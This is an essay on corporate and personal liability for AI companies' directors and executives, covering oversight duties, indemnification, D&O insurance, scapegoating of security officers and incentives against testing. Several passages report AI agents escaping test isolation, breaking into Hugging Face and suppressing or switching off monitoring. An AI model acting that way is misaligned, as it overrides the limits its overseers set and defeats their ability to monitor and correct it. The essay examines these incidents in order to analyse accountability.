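On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and must make sure the company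 fixes any problems they find.

Blue Bell's board had no such committee. Setting one up makes it very hard for shareholders to claim that the directors had no reporting system. But it also exposes directors to the other kind of oversight claim, that they ignored warnings, because warnings now reach them in writing and shareholders can demand the minutes. A director who reads that agents keep escaping and does nothing is in more legal danger than one who never heard about it.

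The committee may still achieve little. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a board that ignored it wouldn't be breaking the law. It also reports that executives of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended without signing. The reported terms don't include a power to stop a test or a release. In July 2026, OpenAI already had a safety committee that could delay releases, but that power couldn't stop a dangerous test, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. A signatory that falsely claims to have adopted the controls could be in more trouble than one that ignores them, since state law already prohibits misleading the public.

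Directors who receive long technical reports may also ask an AI system to summarise them. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on certain experts, but Petrin points out that this protection doesn't cover reliance on AI tools. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, a 2026 case on managers' duties, an Australian federal judge accepted that AI could help directors with their papers, as long as they still read and questioned the papers themselves. Relying on AI summaries is riskier when the reports are about AI. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

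### Should directors answer to the public?

Petrin thinks that directors' existing duties are flexible enough to cover AI, although no court has yet applied Delaware's oversight rules to it. Until one does, he suggests that boards learn which risks to watch from lawsuits that outsiders bring against companies. An American court has held, for example, that releasing a chatbot can create a duty of care to people it might foreseeably harm. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked how their boards would respond. Petrin argues in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, a summary of his work, that successful suits can be red flags that oblige directors to pay closer attention.

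He expects accountability to move from people to companies in the longer run. As AI systems take over more decisions, it gets harder to find a human whose mistake caused the harm, and harder to show that a manager should have foreseen it. He would make companies directly liable for failing to use AI safely, without proof of any individual's fault. If managers' personal liability still mattered at all, it would depend mainly on the systems and controls they set up.

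Moving accountability to the company is reasonable for the harms Petrin mostly discusses, such as wrong information, biased hiring and car crashes. The company can usually pay, and a victim shouldn't have to work out which engineer was careless. It works much less well for a catastrophe, where the company is judgment-proof because nobody can recover more than it has. Boards respond to what outsiders can recover. In the worked example, a board that considered only its company's legal exposure would see $100bn at risk, not $1,000bn.

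Other proposals would widen the duty itself. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argued in 2014 that the usual deference to directors is wrong for big banks, because a big bank's failure damages the whole economy, including its shareholders' other investments. They wanted directors and officers to be liable for taking excessive risks of that kind. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which Congress never passed, would have required directors of very large companies to consider employees, customers and communities.

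The usual objection to making directors answer to everyone is that they could then justify almost anything, and the loose balancing test for public benefit corporations suggests this is a real problem. A duty confined to catastrophic harm would be easier to apply. A judge could ask whether the directors had knowingly exposed the public to a serious risk that they could have reduced with a precaution costing much less than the expected harm. In the worked example they would have, since $6bn of safety work prevents $10bn of expected harm, though they might argue that $6bn is not much less than $10bn. An attorney general would have to enforce the duty, because shareholders would not, and would need the power to act before the release, since no board could pay for the damage afterwards.

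### The next vote on hacking tests

A shareholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the July break-in would probably lose. As in the Blue Bell case, staff had warnings that seem not to have reached the board. But OpenAI's board had a safety committee, and Delaware judges ask whether directors tried to stay informed, not whether they succeeded.

Directors can now less easily plead ignorance of the risks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has called the attack a "warning shot". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that other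 laboratories have the same problem, but this doesn't help a director who says that she had no warning.

If managers now asked the board to approve another round of hacking tests with the models' safeguards off, and the directors agreed without asking what had changed since July, a shareholder could plausibly allege that they consciously ignored the danger. If the directors also knew that the agents would probably get into other people's computers again, they would be close to choosing to break the law.

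Directors who are warned that the isolation for a set of AI tests is faulty could ask for a report, read that engineers have repaired it, and approve the tests. Or they could hire outsiders to try to break out of the isolation, and refuse to approve the tests until the outsiders fail. The second response would make the public much safer, but Delaware law would probably protect the directors equally in both cases, because both are honest responses to the warning.

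A win for the plaintiffs in either California suit would clarify the directors' legal obligations. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that sued in September, alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. It also calls "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Company law does not prohibit externalizing harm, so the nonprofit is using unfair competition law to try to stop it.

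The attorney general is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It might instead count every customer OpenAI misled, and the total would then be far larger. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to surrender its profits from the alleged practices, which would remove the shareholders' reason to want the risk. An order to isolate the tests properly could matter more to the directors, because they would then have a specific legal obligation, and knowingly letting the company disobey it would breach their duty of loyalty.

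Damages for disloyalty would still be a weak threat in the worked example. The executive gains $100m by releasing now. If he also sat on the board, and the release was illegal, a judgment after a catastrophe could take his $5bn fortune. But releasing now has only a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and even after one the plaintiffs might fail to prove bad faith. The company would be bankrupt after a catastrophe, so its trustee would probably bring the claim, and any money recovered would go to creditors, including the victims.

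## Insurance, indemnity and who takes the blame

The executive in the worked example would fear losing his $5bn fortune in court only if he had to pay the judgment himself, and executives who lose civil cases seldom do. Their companies reimburse them (indemnification) and buy insurance for claims that the companies don't have the money or the legal right to reimburse.

### What a Delaware company may pay

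Section 145 of Delaware's company law, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance*, lets a company pay an executive's legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements when outsiders sue him over his work. He must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. In a criminal case, he must also have had no reasonable cause to think his conduct was illegal.

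This test depends on a manager's loyalty to the company, not his care for the public. A manager who rushes out a dangerous model may pass, however careless he was, if he honestly thinks it will make the company rich. He would probably fail if he knew the release was illegal.

The company has less freedom to reimburse directors when shareholders sue on its behalf. If a director owed the company $100m and the company reimbursed him, it would gain nothing. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that a company therefore has no power to pay judgments in these cases, though it can usually pay the director's legal costs. That is why Boeing's insurers, rather than Boeing, paid the settlement over the 737 MAX.

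Almost all listed companies promise, in bylaws or contracts, to indemnify their directors as far as the law permits. They can also pay an executive's legal bills during a case, provided he promises to repay the money if he turns out not to be entitled to it. The *Form S-8* filed by HGV, a timeshare company, describes this rule. Advance payment matters because an executive who had to pay his own lawyers for three years might settle a case he could have won.

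Indemnification weakens some of the fines that lawmakers have proposed for AI executives. An executive fined under the responsible corporate officer doctrine has often acted in good faith, and if so, his company can reimburse him. The FRONTIER Act's civil fines of up to $10m a day raise a similar problem because they don't require wilfulness. If the executive honestly believed his staff were obeying the order, Delaware law would let the company pay, unless a court ruled that the federal Act forbids it.

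### Layers of insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance usually has three parts. Side A pays executives directly when the company can't indemnify them because the law forbids it or the company is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them. Side C covers the company, mostly against suits by investors. The company normally pays a deductible on Sides B and C, but Side A usually has none.

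A company may buy cover for its managers even where it has no power to indemnify them, and PropertyCasualty360's *Sample Delaware Indemnification Provision* (2008) includes a clause to that effect. Large companies buy this cover in layers, known as a tower. One insurer pays the first $10m or $25m, a second pays the next layer, and so on up to a total limit.

Legal costs count towards that limit, and in the biggest cases they can use up most or all of the tower before victims receive anything. Defence costs in the Enron litigation passed $100m, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Escalating D&O Defense Costs Fuel Disputes Between Carriers, Insureds* (2010). Some companies therefore buy extra Side A cover that only the individuals can use.

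A typical insurance policy excludes deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion often applies only after a court has made a final finding. An insurer may also try to cancel the policy if the company lied when it applied. If an AI company hid from its insurer that its agents had escaped, its managers could be left without cover, though many policies protect those who didn't know about the lie.

### How often directors and officers pay

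For *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which an outside director of a listed American company (one who doesn't also manage it) had personally paid damages or legal costs. Settlement papers rarely show who paid, so the three searched court records and news reports, then telephoned 24 law firms that sue companies, 67 that mostly defend companies or insurers, eight large insurers and seven brokers. They found that insurers had made several of the supposed personal payments.

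"Outside Director Liability" found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid out of their own pockets. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against listed companies between 1991 and 2004. Ten of the 13 cases concerned failures of oversight, the closest parallel to an AI company's board that is never told its agents have escaped. WorldCom's twelve outside directors paid $24.75m and ten of Enron's paid $14.5m, though nobody showed that they had knowingly taken part in the frauds.

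Only one of the 13, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, followed a trial. It concerned the sale that directors approved in a two-hour meeting. Insurance covered $10m of the $23.5m settlement, and the family that controlled the buyer paid the rest. The family asked each director to give about $135,000 to charity, and the chief executive made the gift for those who would have struggled to afford it.

Van Gorkom's company was also the only solvent one among the ten oversight cases. In the other nine, the company was bankrupt and its insurance was usually missing, too small or in dispute. Baldwin-United, an insurer that sold D&O policies, hadn't bought one for its own directors.

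More recent figures are similar. *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) studied 652 investor suits filed between 2006 and 2010, of which 253 had settled. Outside directors paid nothing in any of the settlements. Officers paid in 2% of them, with a median payment of $600,000 and a maximum of $30m. About 18% of the suits were still pending, so a few more payments may have followed.

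The same researchers found that outside directors had paid in only 13 (2%) of the 660 settlements from suits filed between 2000 and 2005. That is a higher rate than the telephone survey suggests, although many of these suits probably settled after the survey ended.

Public regulators are far more likely than investors to hold an individual personally responsible. In 65 cases, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought parallel actions over the same conduct. The SEC imposed a fine or a ban on company office in 60 of them, but an officer contributed to the investors' settlement in only five of those 60. The evidence of wrongdoing must have been fairly strong in most of these cases, so weak evidence can't explain why investors got so little from the officers. The investors mainly wanted money, and insurers and companies could provide it more easily than the officers could.

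These studies cover losses to investors. An AI accident would also lead to claims by injured third parties, who might push harder for executives to pay personally, but they too would normally want the money from whoever could pay soonest.

### One $100m judgment

Suppose an AI company's agents get into a payments company's systems during a test and stop its business for weeks. The payments company sues the executive who approved the test, and a court orders him to pay $100m. His legal costs are another $10m. The example rests on several assumptions:

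1. The AI company is a solvent Delaware company that has promised to indemnify him as far as the law allows.
2. Its D&O insurance covers this kind of claim, with a $10m deductible and a limit of $100m above it.
3. The policy excludes deliberate wrongdoing once a court has finally established it, and the insurers can then recover anything they have advanced.
4. Nobody else pays any of the judgment, and the case goes all the way to a final ruling.

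If the court finds that he was merely careless, he acted in good faith, so the company pays his lawyers and the judgment, $110m in total, and the insurers reimburse everything above the deductible. If the court finds that he knew the agents would probably break in and approved the test anyway, the company can no longer indemnify him, the insurers refuse to pay, and he has to repay the legal fees.

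| Who bears the $110m | Ordinary negligence | Proven knowing misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $100m | Nothing |
| The company | $10m | Nothing |
| The executive | Nothing directly, and $200,000 through his 2% stake | $110m |

The $110m is more than the $100m he gains by releasing the model early in the worked example, so damages for knowing misconduct could deter him if he expected to pay them, but he seldom would. If he settled for $80m a week before the verdict, no court would have found that he acted knowingly, and the insurers would probably pay nearly all of the settlement.

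The plaintiff often has a reason to help an executive avoid a finding of deliberate wrongdoing. Most managers don't have $100m, and a victim who proves that such a manager acted deliberately may lose the insurance money, so a sensible lawyer would allege carelessness instead. Recklessness falls between carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing. An executive who ignored a serious risk to strangers may still have believed that he was helping his company, and the result would depend on the board, the policy's wording and perhaps a second lawsuit.

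If a $1,000bn catastrophe bankrupted the company, its promise to indemnify the executive would be worth very little, and even $500m of insurance would cover only a tiny share of the claims. Victims could then take his $5bn personal fortune. Indemnity and insurance therefore weaken deterrence most for accidents that the company survives.

### Sanctions that stay with the executive

A company can't take on a manager's prison sentence or industry ban. Ramesh Balwani, a former executive of the blood-testing start-up Theranos, got nearly 13 years in prison for fraud, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Barclays likewise could not have taken on Jes Staley's ban from senior jobs in British finance.

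A company or insurer can pay an individual's fine unless a rule forbids it. The US law against bribing foreign officials forbids a company to pay a fine imposed on one of its managers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff, or from insuring anyone against them. California law doesn't allow insurance to cover a loss that the insured person caused wilfully. It also forbids insurance for fines in criminal cases, and for penalties and restitution when the attorney general wins under the state's unfair competition law.

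Delaware is more permissive. Its Supreme Court held in 2021 that public policy doesn't prevent a company from insuring its directors against liability for fraud, so coverage depends mainly on what the policy excludes. An AI company based in California and incorporated in Delaware might therefore have a long dispute with its insurers over which state's law applies.

Rules on repaying bonuses are stronger but narrow. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if misconduct forces a listed company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief return a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover bonuses calculated from wrong figures, regardless of who was at fault. The companies may not reimburse the executives or pay for insurance against the loss.

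After UnitedHealth, a health insurer, had to correct its accounts over backdated share options, its senior officers personally gave up about $930m, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Size of D&O Settlements Exploding* (2014). But none of these rules covers pay that an executive earned by releasing an unsafe model. A legislature could extend them to safety breaches, but repayment alone would only put the executive back where he started, and only if the authorities caught him.

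Companies can also get round a ban on paying a manager's fines by raising the manager's salary. A regulator could look for an unusual bonus after a fine, but would find it much harder to tell that a generous contract signed years earlier served the same purpose.

### Insurers leave AI out

Since 2025, some insurers have been excluding AI-related claims from their policies. W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for several types of cover, including D&O insurance. The exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE among the other insurers that have drafted restrictions.

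In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. Fenwick's *The End of Silent AI* explains that it applies to general liability policies, which cover companies for injuries and property damage. It therefore doesn't affect an executive's own cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) expects many insurers to adopt the exclusion because the industry relies heavily on the standard forms.

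Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that courts read "arising out of" broadly, so these exclusions might apply to a claim only loosely connected with AI. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI instead, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla with Lloyd's of London.

If the $100m judgment for negligence fell under Berkley's exclusion, the company would pay all $110m and the executive would still pay nothing directly, though his stake would lose $2.2m. He would have to pay only if the company was bankrupt or shareholders had sued on its behalf. In those cases, without insurance, he would have to use his own money, whatever legislators had decided about personal liability.

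An AI laboratory would have little reason to buy a D&O policy that excluded everything it does. Its executives would probably demand AI cover or a larger promise of indemnity, and some directors might refuse to join. Black and colleagues found that some Silicon Valley companies in the 1980s went without D&O insurance in the hope that uninsured directors would attract fewer lawsuits. This didn't work for Ramtek, a computer graphics company. When Ramtek went bankrupt, two audit committee members paid $300,000 between them, plus legal fees.

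### Uber's security chief

Even a sanction that nobody can insure against may fall on the wrong person, because the head of security is the most obvious person to blame when security fails.

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier theft of drivers' data. He testified to the Commission about how Uber protected its data. In October 2016 hackers used much the same method to download the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Nobody told the Commission about this second theft. Sullivan and his colleagues traced the hackers, paid them $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as research.

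Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed the "contract", but kept the matter from the company's general counsel. A year later he told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers hadn't downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and announced the breach. This account comes from the Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025).

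In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and declined to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. United States* (2026) records that his petition went to the justices' conference of 25 June 2026.

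Lawyers for Uber's former security officer argued that the government had never before prosecuted an individual for how a company handled a cyber incident (MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025)). That may be so, but prosecutors charged him with hiding a breach from an agency that was asking about breaches, not with weak security. The court's account shows that he took a leading part, so he is a poor example of an innocent scapegoat.

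Sullivan was the only person at Uber prosecutors charged, although Kalanick knew something about the arrangement. Uber itself avoided prosecution in 2022 by admitting that its staff had hidden the breach and agreeing to help with the case against Sullivan. A company in that position benefits from presenting the problem as one person's decision.

An AI manager who hid an escape from a federal agency investigating earlier escapes would risk the same obstruction charge as Sullivan. The charge of concealing a felony would be harder to bring. In Sullivan's case, prosecutors had to prove that the hackers had committed a felony. If AI agents break into a company and no human intended it, there may be no felony to conceal.

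### The SolarWinds case

Tim Brown's case is closer to scapegoating. In October 2023 the SEC sued him and SolarWinds, but not the chief executive, claiming that Brown and the company had misled investors about its security. The suit followed the same hack that had led shareholders to sue the board. The SEC sought a fine and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of any listed company.

Brown was head of information security by then, but during the conduct at issue he was a vice-president for security and architecture, as Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* notes. More senior people signed the company's reports to investors.

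In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, some of them because they relied on hindsight and speculation, but let those about a security statement on the company's website proceed. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed a settlement in principle. On 20 November 2025 the SEC instead permanently dropped the case against SolarWinds and Brown, who kept his job. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the court papers don't explain what changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency used its discretion and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

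The dismissal settled little about when a security chief is personally liable for what the company tells investors. Brown paid no fine, but he spent two years defending himself in a case that could have ended his career.

### Power and exposure

A law that made companies name an AI safety officer could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose the law punished the safety officer for the early release in the worked example, instead of the executive who ordered it. Her punishment is a lifetime ban that would cost her $20m in earnings. If the regulator caught one breach in five, her expected loss would be $4m. Shareholders gain $5bn from an immediate release, so the company could pay her many times her expected loss to accept the risk. She might resign instead, which would at least be a warning, but the company could look for a replacement willing to accept it.

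Punishing an executive would change the decision to run a test or release a model only if she could make that decision. She would need written authority to stop a test or a release. Only the board could overrule her, and it would have to record its reasons. She would also need direct access to the directors and protection against dismissal for using her powers. Otherwise the law should punish the executive who can delay the release.

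Some existing rules protect subordinates. British senior managers stay responsible for work they delegate, and responsibilities maps make it harder to pick a scapegoat after an accident. Under *Park*, a person without the power to prevent a violation isn't guilty. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive to personally sign the certificate. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risk and report serious dangers.

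Sullivan's appeal also shows how prosecutors can charge senior executives for crimes their subordinates carry out. US law treats anyone who wilfully causes another person to commit a crime as if he had committed it himself, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that rule because Sullivan had caused Uber to withhold information it had a duty to give. The same rule would apply to a chief executive who told his safety officer to hide an escape, but not to one who made it clear that he preferred not to hear about escapes and let her draw her own conclusions.

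Delaware's rules on legal costs protect a safety officer less than they protect her superiors. A company must pay the costs of a director or officer who successfully defends a case, but the statute's list of officers for this purpose includes the heads of finance and law but not of safety or security. A safety officer is on the list only if she has agreed in writing to be, or is paid enough that the company names her in its SEC filings. Otherwise, without a contract that covers her legal costs, she could win her case and still owe her lawyers several million dollars. She should ask for indemnity and advance payment of fees before she takes the job.

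The SolarWinds case also made security chiefs fear that the SEC would use honest internal risk assessments as evidence against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. An AI safety officer who can't stop a release would have the same reason to be careful about what she puts in writing. But a memo objecting to the release might be her best protection, and it would also protect the public if the chief executive had to answer it before the model went out.

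## Defensive compliance

Defensive compliance is effort that protects a manager from the law without protecting the public, as when a safety officer keeps her doubts out of writing. Critics of personal liability use the term for four reactions to such liability, and a rule that prevents one can encourage another.

The most familiar form of defensive compliance is paperwork that changes nothing. For example, the head of testing asks every team to confirm by email that it followed the safety protocol, every team confirms, and the tests run as they did before.

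Excess caution may reduce the danger, but its harms outweigh its benefits. An executive might cancel a test of a model's hacking ability because the agents could escape. If the company still releases the model, nobody will know how well it can hack.

A manager may also avoid learning about a problem by skipping a test or not asking a question, or avoid leaving a written record by settling everything by phone. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to keep employees' chat messages for an antitrust case, letting many of them be deleted automatically within 24 hours.

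Personal liability may also lead good people to leave or to turn down jobs. A careful candidate for head of safety might read the statute, estimate her chance of punishment and decline, leaving the company to hire someone who worries less.

The incentives in each legal instrument suggest which reaction to expect from it, although nobody has tested these pairings at AI companies.

| Instrument | Reaction it mostly invites | Why |
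|---|---|---|
| Certificate under penalty of perjury | Deliberate ignorance | Only a knowing lie is a crime |
| Named manager who must take reasonable steps | Paperwork | She needs records to show what she did |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Excess caution and departures | A careful executive may still be guilty |
| Prison for reckless violations | Deliberate ignorance | The prosecutor must prove that he saw the risk |
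| Directors' oversight duty | Paperwork | A committee and its minutes are usually a good defence |
| Prison for disobeying an emergency order | Silence towards the regulator | There is no crime until the regulator hears of the danger |

### Effort follows what the law can measure

Even accurate paperwork does harm, because it uses up time that people could have spent on safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Its example is proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had given her classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

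In the simplest version, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. She earns a fixed wage plus α₁ for each unit of effort on the first task and α₂ for each unit on the second. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂), where C is her cost of effort. Because C depends only on her total effort, she puts all of it into the first task if α₁ is larger than α₂. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any reward for the first will draw her away from the second. The full model also accounts for the risk a worker bears when her pay depends on imprecise measurements, but the distortion occurs even if she doesn't mind risk.

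Suppose the head of testing at an AI company, paid only a salary, spends 20 hours a week on a list of twelve standard tests and 20 looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Then a law makes her personally liable if any listed test is missing. In the model, she might now spend 44 hours a week on the list and none on the search. A real person would probably keep some time for the search out of professional pride, but she would have a reason to cut it.

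Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a reward for the measurable part of a job, even when the measurements are good. By the same reasoning, having no personal liability can sometimes be better than making executives liable for failing to complete a checklist. This also fits what happened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when managers seem to have manipulated their accounts less but cut useful spending more.

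The model also implies two remedies. An employer can encourage a task by reducing what the worker earns from competing tasks. For an AI company, this might mean ending bonuses tied to release dates. An employer can also divide tasks differently among workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that one worker should get the easily measured tasks and another the rest. Only the first worker should have strong incentives. So a law might make one manager liable for completing the listed tests, while the people who search for unknown dangers get a salary and no personal liability for what they miss.

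Tsetis, the supplement entrepreneur, disagrees with part of this. He says personal exposure made him look beyond the checklist, and that it makes leaders willing to slow down or refuse even when money is at stake. His account can be consistent with the model. John Park, the supermarket president, was convicted under the food and drug law, which also covers supplements. That law can make an executive liable for a contaminated product whether or not the problem was on a checklist, so he has a reason to look for it.

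### When it pays not to test

Suppose a law requires executives to disclose any dangerous capability they know their model has. Once a company discloses one, the regulator makes it finish extra safety work before release. The prison sentence for hiding a known capability is long enough that no executive tries it. But the law doesn't require testing, so a company can legally avoid the extra work by not testing for dangerous capabilities.

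In the worked example, an immediate release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. Suppose all of this risk comes from one capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and there is a 20% chance the model has it. If the model has the capability, an immediate release has a 10% chance of catastrophe, which the safety work would cut to 5%. Otherwise, the release is safe. A cheap and perfectly reliable test would let the executive find out whether the model has the capability.

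The test would be very valuable to the public. With it, the company could limit the $6bn of safety work to cases where the test finds the capability. The expected cost would be $1.2bn, and the public would still get the full $10bn reduction in expected harm.

The executive, however, expects to lose money by running the test. If it finds the capability, the delay costs his company $6bn but saves it $5bn in expected damages, which is 5% of the $100bn it can pay. The company loses $1bn, and his 2% share of that is $20m. The test finds the capability one time in five, so it costs him $4m on average. If he doesn't test, he has nothing to disclose and releases the model at once.

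A duty to disclose can therefore be worse than no law. Suppose the test is worth $1m to the executive because customers like to see the results. Without the law, he would run it. He might still release a dangerous model, but his staff would know about the danger and could warn people. With the law, the test costs him $3m more than he gains, so he doesn't run it and nobody learns of the danger.

Prosecutors can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court limited this idea in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A defendant who thought there was only a 20% chance that the fact was true would probably not meet this standard.

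Testing can also increase what the executive owes in a civil case. In the example of the $100m judgment, he would pay nothing if he had merely been careless, but $110m if a court found he had known the agents would probably break in. If he had received a test report predicting the break-in, it would be the plaintiff's best evidence that he knew.

A duty to test reverses the incentive. Suppose the company must run the test before release and send the result to the regulator. A missing result is easy to notice, so the executive expects to be caught if he skips the test, and any personal penalty above $4m makes him run it. If the regulator noticed only half the missing results, the penalty would have to exceed $8m. That is still far below the $100m needed, even if he were certain to be caught, to make him delay release without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

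A negligence rule would work in the same direction, because skipping an obvious test would count as the fault. But if the rule applied only after a catastrophe, the executive would face the penalty in just 2% of cases, so the penalty would have to be as bad for him as losing $200m to deter him.

The executive could still choose a bad test. If the test detected the dangerous capability in only a quarter of the models that had it, his average loss would fall from $4m to $1m. A model that passed would still have about a 16% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 20% chance before the test.

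American chemical law had a similar gap for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. But before the Environmental Protection Agency could require tests, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. Companies that had never tested a chemical had little to report. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

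### Bankers with more to lose

The history of American banking suggests that companies whose managers have more to lose are safer, at least in some conditions. They would be no safer if managers responded to liability only with paperwork and evasion.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. A banker whose bank failed could lose personal wealth as well as his shares. Under the old rules, a wife's property largely passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it too. New state laws protected her property, but only for couples who married after the law changed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

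Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, delayed recognising losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Better paperwork alone cannot explain why banks whose managers faced more personal liability lost less, so those managers must have been lending more carefully.

The bankers' wedding dates weren't random, and those who married later were probably younger. But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which is hard to explain by age alone. The study measures the effect of reducing liability. Imposing liability on managers who had never faced it might have a different effect, especially if they could hire lawyers to help them avoid it.

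Shareholders in most American banks had a different kind of exposure, called double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned a share with a face value of $100 could lose what she paid for it and owe up to another $100. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system in the 1860s, said the purpose of double liability was to keep shareholders and directors away from "hazardous operations".

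Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tested his claim on about 4,200 state-regulated banks in the Great Depression, some in states with double liability and others in states with ordinary limited liability. They compared banks of similar size in neighbouring states, staying within the same Federal Reserve district because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently. They also used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to check whether one state's economy had done worse.

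The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with limited liability. Distress included permanent and temporary closures, takeovers, and emergency sales of new shares. Limited-liability banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over. The extra payments under double liability arrived only after a bank had failed, so they can't have kept any bank open. The difference must have come from how people behaved beforehand.

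Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) argue in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* that double liability changes how depositors behave. Depositors who expect shareholders to cover some of their losses have less reason to watch the bank, so its managers may feel freer to take risks. The researchers compared banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, which did not. Before the Depression, they found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held relative to their assets. During the Depression, the limited-liability banks lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than the double-liability banks, a difference about as large as the median decline.

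The two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate and colleagues also found that limited-liability banks looked no weaker in 1928, judging by their borrowing and cash. They suspect the extra risk was hidden in the loans, or that bankers gambled after their first losses. But runs by frightened depositors can also close a bank, so some of the 29% may reflect calmer depositors at double-liability banks.

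Earlier research is mixed too. Mitchener and Richardson found that banks in limited-liability states borrowed more and took more risk, particularly where the state required them to join the new federal deposit insurance scheme. Other studies reviewed by Aldunate and colleagues found either no link between liability and failure in the Depression, or that banks with limited liability failed less often in some crises. On balance, the evidence suggests that personal liability makes bankers more careful. The New England study is the cleaner test because it concerns managers.

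Care and excess caution are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) examines banks in California during and after the Panic of 1893. Shareholders in state banks had unlimited liability, while shareholders in national banks had double liability. Among state banks, the usual measures of a bank's health predicted closures forced by creditors or regulators, but not voluntary closures. Voluntary closures depended on the presidents' personal exposure, their wealth and local economic risks.

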